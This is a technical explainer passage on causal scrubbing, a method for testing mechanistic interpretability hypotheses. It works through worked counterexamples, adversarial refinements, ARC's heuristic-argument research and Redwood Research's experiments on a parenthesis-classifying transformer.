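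One commenter on the later post defended the average loss, arguing that a researcher in AI alignment might want to know why a model does well on a validation set in order to predict whether it will also do well on some new kind of data. If the interference is random, understanding it doesn't help with that prediction. The commenter also considered a heuristic to be noise if it fires on some inputs but doesn't affect the model's average performance.

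The reader who had proposed KL divergence thought this reasoning failed by its own standards. If a researcher claims that part of a network computes f, and it really computes f plus some amount of g, then the claim is false and the measure should show it. Otherwise people can propose any hypothesis they like and attribute the discrepancies to small random fluctuations. For example, if the network uses only the sign of a certain value, as a hypothesis might claim, then doubling that value should not change the outputs. If the outputs do change, the network also uses the value's size, regardless of what happens to the average loss.

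This matters in practice when the model is run on new data. A heuristic that contributes nothing on the old data may be essential on the new data, and remnants of memorised training examples that were harmless may ruin the model's performance. A very general algorithm also contains checks for exceptional cases, most of which seem useless on a narrow dataset. A researcher who discards everything that doesn't affect the average loss could conclude that the network has learned a narrow solution when it has learned a general one.

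In the sum with the offset, the hypothesis that passed fails if the last number is 10 or −10 instead of 1 or −1. The model is still always 2 too high, but scrubbing under the same hypothesis now gives errors of 2, 18, 22 and 2, which average 11. The model used the last number all along, but scrubbing did not reveal this on the original dataset because the number was small.

Even the neuron's interference, the standard example of harmless noise, can greatly increase the loss on different data. Suppose both variables are nonzero on every input in the new data, instead of on one in 81, and each equals 3 or −3. A researcher who expects the interference to add 2.56 to the loss, as it did before, will predict a loss of 12.8. The actual loss is 217.6, because an error that used to be rare now affects every input.

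Despite the example, the average loss can still be useful to a researcher who only wants to explain how a model performs on one dataset. But the commenter who defended it wanted to predict performance on a new dataset, and the reply is stronger for that purpose. Whether interference is harmless depends on how often features occur together, and a researcher can't learn from a test on the old data how often that will happen in the new data. Chan advised trying several measures. If a circuit does well on one of them and badly on all the others, the researcher has probably fitted it to that measure.

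## Hypotheses that make the model look better than it is

The false hypotheses in the previous section passed because a single wrong claim helped the model on some inputs and hurt it on others. Two wrong claims in the same hypothesis can also offset each other if one makes the model look better than it is.

Scrubbing destroys every correlation that a hypothesis leaves out, and Chan and colleagues gave several examples in which destroying a correlation improves the model's performance. Such improvements make causal scrubbing a less strict test, because they can make up for the performance lost through an important omission. A hypothesis can therefore recover 100% of the loss without including everything the performance depends on.

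### Guessing hashes

A hash function turns a number into a string of bits that looks random. In one of the counterexamples, the model has to name the last bit of a number's hash. Each input consists of a number and a mode, easy or hard, and the two modes are equally common. The model can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", for these rewards:

| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
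| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 in easy mode and −5 in hard mode. The model therefore guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, for an overall average of 0.25.

Now suppose a researcher claims that the model gives its usual guess in easy mode but knows the correct answer in hard mode. The interpretation graph has a single node after the input, whose value is that guess or that correct answer. Scrubbing can swap any two inputs with the same value at this node, including an easy input and a hard one:

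| Reference input | Replacement input | Probability | Scrubbed output | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy, with the same guess | ¼ | The same guess | 0.5 |
| Easy | Hard, with that guess as its correct answer | ¼ | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Hard | Easy, with a guess that is correct for the hard input | ¼ | The correct answer | 10 |
| Hard | Hard, with the same correct answer | ¼ | "I don't know" | 0 |

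The scrubbed average is (0.5 + 0 + 10 + 0)/4 = 2.625, more than ten times the model's actual average. Performance in easy mode drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but in hard mode it rises from 0 to 5.

The extra reward comes from the interpretation graph. Finding an easy input whose guess happens to be correct for the hard one requires the correct hash, which the interpretation graph computes. This information then reaches the output through the choice of replacement input. The definition of a hypothesis allows this, because the nodes of I can compute any function of the input, including ones the network can't.

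### Noise that shrinks when it is split

In the one-neuron network, interference contributes 2.56 to the average loss of 3.2, and resampling the whole interference term leaves the loss unchanged. But a researcher could also write the term as the sum of two equal halves:

2·w1·w2·x1·x2 = w1·w2·x1·x2 + w1·w2·x1·x2

This rewrite changes nothing in an ordinary run. But if scrubbing takes the halves from two different inputs, they no longer match. Each half has a quarter of the original variance, and the variances of independent terms add, so the total variance is half what it was. The interference now contributes 1.28, and the scrubbed loss is 1.92.

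With n equal pieces, each has 1/n² of the original variance and their sum has 1/n of it:

| Pieces | Loss from interference | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 105% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 107.5% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 109% |

As the number of pieces grows, the loss approaches 0.64, the loss that mean ablation gives. So a researcher who splits a term finely enough brings back a problem that resampling was supposed to avoid.

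By default, unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input, so both halves would come from the same input. The noise shrinks only if the researcher chooses to sample the halves separately or if they feed into different nodes. Redwood Research saw a similar effect in its experiments on the parenthesis classifier.

For any two terms R and S,

variance of (R + S) = variance of R + variance of S + 2 · covariance of R and S

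and separate draws remove the covariance. The sum therefore becomes less variable if the covariance is positive, as it is for two halves of the same term, and more variable if it is negative, as it is for two errors that normally cancel.

### Leaving out the parts that hold a heuristic back

Networks often rely on heuristics that don't always apply, and may contain other components that counteract these heuristics. Redwood Research gives the example of the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues found while studying the Mary and John task. These heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, while the main name-copying heads raise it.

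Suppose that two copying heads raise Mary's logit relative to John's by 3 and by 1, and that an inhibitory head lowers it by 1. If a hypothesis leaves out a head, scrubbing takes its output from a sentence about other people, so the head no longer affects the gap between Mary and John. Counting only these two names, the losses are:

| Heads in the hypothesis | Gap between the logits | Loss |
|---|---|---|
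| All three | 3 | 0.049 |
| Both copying heads | 4 | 0.018 |
| The stronger copying head | 3 | 0.049 |
| The stronger copying head and the inhibitory head | 2 | 0.127 |

A hypothesis that omits only the inhibitory head gives a lower loss than the model's, because it overstates what copying contributes. If it also omits the weaker copying head, the two omissions cancel and the loss equals the model's. The previous section's remedies, comparing losses or outputs input by input, would not reveal the missing heads, because the gap between the two names is 3 on every such sentence, with or without scrubbing.

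The inhibitory head looks purely harmful because the dataset contains only sentences where copying the name is right. If the copying heads favoured the wrong name on more than about 3% of inputs, the inhibitory head would lower the average loss by making the model less confident in its mistakes. Researchers who choose a dataset where a heuristic always works are therefore especially likely to overlook the components that counteract it.

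### How a surplus hides a gap

A surplus is easy to see when nothing offsets it. To get a baseline for the hash game, we can shuffle the pairs of mode and correct answer against the model's outputs. The average reward is then −1.125, because the model guesses on half of the hard inputs. Relative to this baseline, the false hypothesis recovers 273%, which shows that it does not match the model.

But a hypothesis can combine a surplus with a missing mechanism. In the one-neuron network, splitting the interference into two halves lowers the scrubbed loss by 1.28. Suppose the researcher also rewrites the term for the second variable, 0.8·x2², as 0.6·x2² + 0.2·x2² and claims that the smaller part is unimportant. This claim is false, because the network would do worse if it represented x2 less strongly. The claim alone raises the scrubbed loss by the same 1.28, from 3.2 to 4.48. With both changes,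 the scrubbed loss is 3.2 again and the hypothesis recovers 100%, even though it ignores a quarter of the neuron's x2² term.

An automated search could propose such a hypothesis even if a person might never do so. Redwood Research hoped to use optimization algorithms to find the explanations that best predict a model's behaviour, and had done some work on this. A search that only has to match the observed loss can do so by finding the missing mechanism or by adding a surplus of the right size. Chan and colleagues concluded that matching the loss is not enough to pick out true explanations. They wanted a method that would remain trustworthy under powerful optimization.

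### Letting an adversary add detail

In all these examples, the hypothesis leaves out a correlation that would make the model look worse if the test preserved it. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed a second stage of testing, in which an adversary (a person or a program) adds detail to the hypothesis. If this changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis has left out something that matters and fails. They credited most of this idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory.

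In the hash game, the adversary can add the mode to the hypothesis, so that scrubbing has to replace easy inputs with easy ones and hard inputs with hard ones. The model then answers "I don't know" on every hard input again, and the average drops from 2.625 to 0.25. For the neuron, the adversary can require the two halves of the interference to come from the same input. The hypothesis that also leaves out a quarter of the x2 term then has a loss of 4.48 instead of 3.2. In the Mary and John example, the adversary can add the inhibitory head to the hypothesis that includes only the stronger copying head, which raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.127.

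The adversary can also add so much detail that no two inputs are interchangeable. Scrubbing then changes nothing, and the score returns to 100%. Any hypothesis that scores well above or below 100% therefore fails immediately. If a hypothesis scores close to 100%, the adversary instead has to search for a partial addition that moves the score away from 100%.

In the adversarial version of scrubbing, Chan and colleagues wanted both sides to be able to ask that certain activations come from the same input. They therefore preferred to draw a separate input for each unimportant node by default, so that anyone who thinks a correlation matters has to name it.

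The second stage requires combining the original hypothesis with the adversary's additions. Chan and colleagues call this operation join and describe it in two equivalent ways. In terms of swaps, join(h1, h2) permits a swap only if both h1 and h2 permit it. In terms of graphs, the researcher first gives the two hypotheses the same shape, and each node of the new interpretation graph then holds the pair of earlier values. In the hash game, one such pair is "hard mode, answer 1". Joining can only remove permitted swaps, so the new hypothesis preserves every correlation that either of the old ones preserved.

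### Choosing the worst swap

In a later discussion, Shlegeris asked why causal scrubbing should always use the fullest set of swaps that a hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is true, no permitted set should change the result, so a researcher could instead use the set that makes the hypothesis look worst. He thought this was equivalent to letting an adversary choose h2 and then scrubbing with join(h1, h2).

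Another participant pointed out that an adversary who chooses the swaps directly can use the single worst replacement for every input in a group. No join allows this, because scrubbing still draws at random within the smaller groups that a join creates.

The previous section's example of a sum with an offset shows the difference. The model's output is always 2 too high, and the false hypothesis is that the last number, which is 1 or −1, doesn't matter. If the adversary always replaces the last number with 1, the average absolute error rises from 2 to 3, which exposes the mistake. A join can't expose it, because 1 and −1 remain equally common among the replacements however the adversary groups the inputs. The output is still 2 too high on average, and because it is never too low, the average absolute error stays at 2.

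But testing with the worst swap can also reject a hypothesis that a researcher would want to keep. In the one-neuron network, the adversary could add an interference of 14.4 to every output, although the network produces interference that large on only one input in 81. The loss would rise from 3.2 to more than 200, even under the hypothesis that Chan and colleagues consider correct. Worst-swap testing thus requires a hypothesis to account for rare noise, which they wanted to avoid by using average loss. Another participant in the discussion expected the method to catch errors that cancel, but noted that a maximum is less informative than an average about how wrong a hypothesis is.

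*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) applies a related idea to ordinary circuits. The method samples many pairs of an ordinary input and a corrupted one, and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted input. For each pair, it calculates the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and it reports the maximum or a high percentile instead of the mean. The worst case among the sampled pairs may be much milder than the worst case an adversary could construct. The method also does not resample activations inside the circuit, so it does not test claims about what they represent.

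### Rewrites that cannot be combined

The adversarial scheme fails when the two sides rewrite the network into graphs too different in shape to merge into one that contains the nodes of both.

The one-neuron network shows how this can happen. The researcher's graph multiplies out the square, so it has separate terms for x1², x2² and the interference, but it doesn't contain the weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2, which the neuron computes before squaring. An adversary might want to make a claim about that sum, using a graph that lacks the separate terms. In this small case someone could probably find a graph that suits both, but there is no general procedure for finding one.

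Banning rewrites would rule out most of the explanations Chan and colleagues wanted to test. They wrote that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

Redwood Research had a related difficulty with a generalized form of causal scrubbing, in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps instead of permitting or forbidding them. This would allow swaps between inputs with nearly equal features, and researchers could search for hypotheses with gradient descent. But there are several ways to combine two such hypotheses, and it wasn't clear which was right.

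The adversary's additions also raise the question of how to reward specific explanations. Chan and colleagues considered limiting how much each hypothesis could reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs, so that nobody could win by forbidding most swaps, but they did not work this out. They also expected that people would usually be unable to understand the explanations from such a contest. This worried them less because they were most interested in uses where AI systems or ordinary programs would process the explanations.

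### Explanations that later arguments can overturn

Redwood Research regards explanations of neural networks as defeasible. Unlike a correct mathematical proof, which settles a question for good, an explanation may be reasonable to accept now and to give up when someone offers a better argument. The three counterexamples follow this pattern, since each hypothesis predicts the wrong performance until someone points out the correlation it neglects. Chan and colleagues had hoped that causal scrubbing might check explanations the way programs such as Lean and Coq check proofs. They came to suspect that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist, and settled for a weaker standard.

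They took this view from ARC's work on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until an argument shows otherwise. A reader's comment on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* describes these arguments as a way to treat part of a system as noise, or two parts as statistically independent. Causal scrubbing hypotheses do much the same in treating a node as unimportant or permitting separate draws.

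ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an event that occurs only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the event's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, which a researcher can estimate from about 3 million samples by measuring each condition separately. Observing the event itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if someone later shows that the three conditions always occur together because they have the same cause, the estimate rises to 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The person who shows this plays the same role as an adversary who adds a missing correlation to a hypothesis.

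### What ARC has achieved since 2025

In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. According to the principle, an algorithm that receives a suitable explanation of the network can do at least as well in the same amount of time. If the time is enough for about 1/ε² runs of the network, then

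average squared error ≤ ε² · variance of the output

which is the accuracy of ordinary sampling. The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but it means roughly that the algorithm works from the structure of the network and never assumes that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has.

ARC's first version of the principle had a flaw much like the one in the hash game, because the explanation could just state the average output. To prevent this, ARC now requires the algorithm to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network and limits the explanation to roughly the size of the network, so an explanation that only stored the answers would usually be too long. Causal scrubbing has no rule limiting what the interpretation graph may compute.

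ARC also stopped requiring its algorithm to verify that an explanation is true, which is central to causal scrubbing. In the version meant for practical use, another program builds the explanation while monitoring the network's training, and the guarantee is that the resulting estimates are accurate on average. This avoids the need for an adversary to attack a finished explanation, but it depends on a program that reliably produces good explanations.

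The clearest results so far concern networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate statistics layer by layer, including correlations among several neurons. In theory, for a fixed depth, its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because the researchers had not optimized the code. ARC has also developed fairly general methods for problems involving averages of random products.

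Trained networks are harder because training can make a few complicated correlations very important. The algorithm ignores most such correlations, so ARC expects to need an explanation that identifies which ones to track. Chan and colleagues gave the adversary the same task. By mid-2026, ARC researchers still did not fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind, and one of them called many of the group's ideas about it "half-baked".

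A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope that gradient descent could find heuristic arguments the same way it finds networks, once researchers know what loss to minimize. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

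## Hypotheses that pass because they claim too little

A hypothesis can also pass because it claims very little. Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis permits few swaps, or the dataset has few suitable inputs, the test has few chances to reveal an error.

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris described the method as a way to compute a prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that the average output will stay the same after all the permitted swaps. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, and a vague enough one leads to a prediction that cannot fail.

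### The claim that everything matters

In the extreme case, the researcher gives I the same nodes and edges as G and lets every node of I store all the values it receives. Each node then holds the entire input, so two inputs are interchangeable only if they are identical. Scrubbing therefore replaces every activation with itself, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss for any network whose loss is lower on the correct labels than on shuffled ones.

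In a comment on Redwood Research's post, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the claim that everything matters the null hypothesis, because it represents knowing nothing about a model. It can still be a sensible place to start, and Chan and colleagues suggested beginning with a very broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score. The researcher learns from how far the score falls as they add claims, not from the initial 100%.

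Another reader asked whether researchers could also make swaps that should change the behaviour, and check that it does change. In the network that computes a OR b, the null hypothesis does not permit swapping b between (1, 0) and (1, 1), but M stays 1 when b is swapped, so this test would count against the null hypothesis. It would also change what a hypothesis means, because in causal scrubbing, not permitting a swap doesn't imply that the swap would change the behaviour. A member of the Redwood team liked the general idea but worried that such swaps could take the model so far outside its normal range that even a correct explanation of its normal behaviour might fail.

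### One node that sorts a list

More useful hypotheses can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a network sorts lists of four numbers. I has a single node for the sorted list, and c matches that node with the network's output. The test can then swap [3, 1, 4, 2] and [4, 3, 2, 1], since both become [1, 2, 3, 4]. Every network that sorts correctly will pass, whichever algorithm it uses.

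A hypothesis that splits the algorithm into steps can fail. Suppose the network uses merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. On [3, 1, 4, 2], node L holds the sorted left half, [1, 3], and node R holds the sorted right half, [2, 4].

A researcher wrongly believes that the network uses quicksort, which splits a list around one of its elements, here the first. Under this hypothesis, L holds the numbers below the first element and R holds the rest, both sorted. For [3, 1, 4, 2], L would be [1, 2] and R would be [3, 4].

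Under the quicksort hypothesis, L can take its activation from [3, 4, 1, 2], where 1 and 2 are again the numbers below the first element. But L actually holds [3, 4] on that list. Even if R doesn't change, merging [3, 4] with [2, 4] gives [2, 3, 4, 4], which is wrong because the 1 is missing.

The earlier test of 24 ways to add four digits succeeded for the same reason, because each hypothesis specified the intermediate sums. A hypothesis with a single node for the total would have passed regardless of the order in which the graph added the digits. Scheurer and colleagues consider this obvious in theory but easy to forget in practice. When a task has a familiar algorithm, a researcher can easily mistake "this part sorts a list" for a claim about how the network sorts it.

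### Two numbers and their reciprocals

Scheurer and colleagues recommend more specific hypotheses, but their own example shows that extra detail doesn't always help. The input is two digits from 1 to 9, x0 and x1, and the label depends on which is larger. The graph compares the reciprocals, 1/x0 and 1/x1. This works for positive numbers because

1/x0 > 1/x1 exactly when x0 < x1

The false interpretation is that the graph compares x0 and x1 directly. It has a single node for the comparison, which corresponds to the whole calculation with reciprocals. With 10,000 resampled inputs, the test gave these losses:

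| Interpretation | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|
| The graph compares the reciprocals | 0 |
| The graph compares the numbers directly | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.49 |

If the researcher adds separate nodes for x0 and x1 and matches them with the nodes that hold the reciprocals, the more specific hypothesis is wrong about both nodes but still passes. Two inputs have the same x0 exactly when they have the same 1/x0, so every permitted swap replaces a reciprocal with an equal one. The quicksort hypothesis failed because it grouped the inputs differently from the network, but this one groups them the same way.

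The two interpretations differ only outside the dataset. The reciprocals of −2 and 3 are −½ and ⅓, so the graph ranks −2 above 3. Scheurer and colleagues warn that an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most harmful implementation that fits it, because two implementations can agree on every test input and behave very differently on other inputs.

### Axioms for the intermediate values

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose a stricter standard and discuss this pair of graphs. They adapt an idea from program analysis, where researchers study a program by following simplified versions of its values. For each step of the network, the researcher supplies two translations. The abstraction α turns an activation into a value in the interpretation, and the concretization γ turns such a value back into an activation.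 Four axioms then have to hold on nearly all inputs:

- **Prefix equivalence:** after any number of steps, α turns the network's activation into the value that the interpretation gives.
- **Component equivalence:** each step of the interpretation, applied to the translated activation from the step before, gives the translation of the network's next activation.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the interpretation carries out the first few steps, γ translates the result and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.
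- **Component replaceability:** the output also stays the same if the interpretation carries out only one step and the network does all the others.

Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and then measures the final result. It never compares an activation with the value it supposedly represents. The equivalence axioms require this comparison, so the researcher has to specify how the network encodes each value.

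The axioms alone still don't distinguish the two graphs. If α(v) = 1/v and γ(u) = 1/u, the translations take the reciprocals that the false interpretation leaves out, and all four axioms hold. Palumbo and colleagues can reject this interpretation only by restricting the translations, for example to linear functions. A straight line meets the curve 1/v at no more than two points, so a linear α can recover the right number for at most two of the nine digits.

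The equivalence axioms are needed here because replaceability alone would not expose the mistake. The numbers −x0 and −x1 are in the same order as the reciprocals, so the linear function γ(u) = −u could replace both reciprocals without changing any output.

Restricting the translations could make a correct interpretation fail. Many interpretability researchers assume that networks represent features as directions, and a linear α suits that assumption, but a network might encode a feature along a curve. Causal scrubbing doesn't need any assumption about the encoding, which is why it can't distinguish x0 from 1/x0.

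Palumbo and colleagues, who proposed these axioms, used them to evaluate an interpretation of a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of two-part logical conditions can all be true at once.

### Features that occur together

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If the features are strongly correlated but sometimes occur apart, mistaking one for the other lowers a hypothesis's score only slightly.

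Suppose a node detects feature A, the model answers with A, and A is also the correct label. A researcher thinks the node detects feature B. Each feature is true on half the inputs, and the two disagree on a share p of inputs, equally often in each direction. Scrubbing takes the node's activation from an input with the same value of B. The answer is then wrong if A and B disagree on exactly one of the two inputs, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Shuffling the labels gives a loss of ½, so

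loss recovered = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)²

| Inputs where A and B disagree | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 20% | 36% |

Redwood Research considers this a common way for an interpretation to be partly correct, and says that how serious it is depends on how reliable the explanation has to be. A 1% disagreement could be crucial to someone worried about rare failures, even if it may not matter to someone summarizing the model's usual behaviour.

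*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises a similar problem for causal abstraction. In its example, the two parts of the input are always equal, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A simplified model counts as a valid abstraction of the original on these inputs. But on (1, 0), it predicts 0 for both later values, while the original gives 1 for both.

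The post argues that the simplified model can't be defended on the grounds that (1, 0) never occurs, because mechanistic interpretability is supposed to reveal how an algorithm works, partly so that researchers can predict what it will do in new cases. An explanation that is valid only because two inputs have always matched can't support such predictions.

A researcher who suspects this kind of confusion can choose data in which one feature occurs without the other, as Olsson and colleagues did with random tokens, but someone has to think of the rival feature first.

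### Inputs with no partner

A hypothesis may permit swaps that need inputs the dataset doesn't contain. Redwood Research's example of a text with particular names at six positions is an extreme case, because the dataset probably contains no other text that matches it. More often, a group contains only a few inputs, so the algorithm frequently draws the reference input again.

Suppose the dataset has N inputs and a feature takes k equally common values. The probability that the algorithm draws the reference itself is about

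(k/N) · (1 − e^(−N/k))

For a dataset of 10,000 inputs, this gives:

| Possible values of the feature | Draws that change nothing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.5% |

With a million possible values, the test makes a real replacement in only about one draw in 200, so even a badly wrong claim about the feature would barely change the average loss. A researcher can detect this by counting how often x′ differs from the reference, but not from the score alone.

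In its 2022 post, Redwood Research suggested generating matching inputs but did not work out a procedure. Generating them is fairly easy for strings of parentheses, since a program can write new strings with a given property. For web text, a researcher could insert the required names into other passages, but the resulting text might be unlike anything in the original dataset. The network might then respond to the awkward wording as well as to the names.

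### Nearly equal values

Exact agreement is often too strict for continuous features. Redwood Research acknowledged that requiring it is inconsistent with accepting hypotheses that recover less than 100% of the loss, as researchers do in practice. If they tolerate small errors in the score, they could also tolerate small differences between feature values.

Rounding is a simple way to do this within the ordinary method. Suppose a number z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model correctly outputs z. The researcher divides the range into intervals of width w and lets the node of I record only which interval z is in. The average squared error after a swap is w²/6, and the shuffled-label loss is 1/6, so

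loss recovered = 1 − w²

Intervals of width 0.1 would recover 99%. The missing 1% is due only to rounding, since the network does represent z. But the boundaries between intervals are arbitrary, so the test can swap 0.201 with 0.299 but not with 0.199, which is much closer.

Generalized causal scrubbing removes these boundaries by giving each swap a probability. For example, the probability of replacing z with z′ could be proportional to

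e^(−(z − z′)² / 2h²)

so that close values are likely replacements and distant ones are very unlikely. The width h determines how strict the hypothesis is. Ordinary causal scrubbing is the special case in which all the inputs in a group are equally likely and all others have probability zero.

Redwood Research had experimented with this version "a bit" by 2022 but left conceptual problems open. As h shrinks, the replacements get closer to the original values and the loss approaches the model's. An automated search optimized only to match that loss could therefore keep shrinking h until it returned to the claim that everything matters.

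In its published experiments, Redwood Research instead relied on the predicted-activation rewrite. When testing the parenthesis classifier, for example, the researchers predicted part of a head's output from the proportion of open parentheses. The rewrite works only if the researcher knows enough about the encoding to make the prediction.

### Rewarding specific hypotheses

Scheurer and colleagues think a procedure for evaluating interpretations should include some measure of specificity. Chan and colleagues' idea of a budget for reducing entropy is a step toward such a measure, since a hypothesis that forbids more swaps leaves less randomness in the inputs. For example, in the network that computes a OR b, the three copies of the input would have an entropy of 6 bits if they were independent.

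| Hypothesis | Entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters | 2.00 | 4.00 | 100% |
| One node computes a OR b from the whole input | 3.19 | 2.81 | 100% |
| M computes a OR b from two separate bits | 5.19 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Only a matters | 5.69 | 0.31 | 33% |

Three of these hypotheses have a perfect score, but they differ greatly in how easily they could have failed. A budget of 1 bit would exclude the single-node hypothesis and the claim that everything matters. It would allow the detailed correct hypothesis and the false one, and the score would then distinguish between them.

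However, the reduction depends on how the researcher draws the network. Suppose they merge the nodes for a and b into M, so that M receives the whole input at once. The graph then has only two copies of the input, and the maximum entropy is 4 bits. The single-node hypothesis still has an entropy of 3.19 bits, so it reduces the entropy by only 0.81 bits, the same amount as the detailed hypothesis does in the original graph. A budget would therefore need a rule about which graphs to compare. Chan and colleagues only sketched the idea, and they allow researchers to redraw the network freely.

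Even on a fixed graph, entropy would not distinguish the two hypotheses in the example with reciprocals, that a node holds x0 and that it holds 1/x0. Both permit exactly the same swaps, so any measure based only on swaps must give them the same specificity as well as the same score.

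## What the method found in trained models

In 2022, Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to two small trained transformers, the parenthesis classifier and the two-layer language model. Both studies started from an explanation that earlier work supported, and both found that it was incomplete.

### A transformer that checks parentheses

The classifier takes a string of up to 40 parentheses and predicts whether it is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has its own closing one later in the string. It has three layers with two attention heads each. The researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. Each position can attend to both earlier and later positions. Position 0 holds a start marker, and the parentheses start at position 1. The model produces its output at position 0.

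The training data included strings designed to be difficult, but the researchers ran the scrubbing tests only on random strings, of which 26% are balanced. The model classifies 99.99% of the random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

Earlier work at Redwood suggested that the model reads the string from right to left and keeps track of proportions. Let p(i) be the share of opening parentheses among those from position i to the end. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

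- **Count test:** the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and p(1) is exactly ½.
- **Horizon test:** p(i) is never above ½.

| String | p(1), p(2), ... | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | ½, ⅓, 0, 0 | pass | pass |
| `())(` | ½, ⅓, ½, 1 | pass | fail |
| `())` | ⅓, 0, 0 | fail | pass |

Under the hypothesis, head 0.0 computes the proportions. It spreads its attention roughly evenly over its own position and all later ones. It adds one vector, h₁, for each opening parenthesis and an almost exactly opposite vector, h₂, for each closing one, so its output at position i is close to

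p(i) · h₁ + (1 − p(i)) · h₂

The first two MLP layers turn these proportions into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to position 0. Head 2.1 checks whether every position passes the horizon test and writes the result to position 0.

### Three claims about the heads

Redwood Research divided this explanation into three claims:

1. Only heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 pass important information directly to the output. The first two report the count test, and head 2.1 reports the horizon test.
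2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on position 1. They use the parenthesis there and the output of head 0.0, which encodes p(1) along a particular direction.
3. Head 2.1 depends on every position, and what matters at each one is whether the string passes the horizon test there.

The researchers ran each test on 2,000 scrubbed samples:

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
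| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

The scores fall as the hypothesis becomes more specific because each new claim permits more replacements, often several layers deep. Testing claim 1 alone takes four replacement inputs, one for each of the three heads and one for the rest of the model, while testing all three claims together takes up to 51. If a claim is slightly wrong, every additional replacement is another chance for the mistake to affect the output.

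The researchers observed that the loss for all three claims, 1.22, is roughly the sum of the losses in the two rows above it. But both of those losses include the 0.30 from claim 1. If the extra losses from claims 2 and 3 added up, the combined loss would be 0.91. Together, the errors in these two claims therefore raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### What the failures revealed

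The first version of claim 1 assumed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 only check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. It recovered 88% of the loss. This version allowed a balanced string to receive an activation from a string such as `)(`, which has equal numbers but starts with a closing parenthesis. The heads treat such strings as unbalanced, so the replacement made the model more likely to misclassify the balanced string. When the researchers added a check on the first parenthesis to the claim, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65 and the share of loss recovered rose to 93%.

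They pointed out that the 88% alone gave no clear sign of a mistake, because the two versions of the test agree on most random strings.

Claim 2 has less support than its score suggests. As a check, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output with its output on a random string wherever it feeds into heads 1.0 and 2.0. This lowered the score only from 88% to 84%. They considered the drop significant, and it shows that head 0.0 matters on these paths, but most of the 88% does not depend on the claim that head 0.0 supplies the count.

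They then tested how head 0.0 encodes the proportion, using the predicted-activation rewrite with

φ(p) = (2p − 1) · (h₁ − h₂) / 2

The score stayed at 88%, which supports the proposed encoding.

Claim 3 was the hardest to satisfy. In its first version, the test took head 2.1's input at each position from a different string that gives the same result on the horizon test there. It recovered only 77%, and almost all the loss came from balanced strings, where the average was 3.61. Head 2.1 looks for a failure anywhere in the string, so a single misleading input can make it reject a balanced one. Suppose 2% of the replacements carry some sign of imbalance that the hypothesis doesn't mention. In a string of 40 parentheses, the chance of at least one such replacement is

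1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

One source of these signals was head 0.0, which also gives some attention to earlier positions. The researchers therefore replaced p(i) with a weighted average of the proportions before and after the point where the string is split:

adjusted p(i) = b · p(before i) + (1 − b) · p(i)

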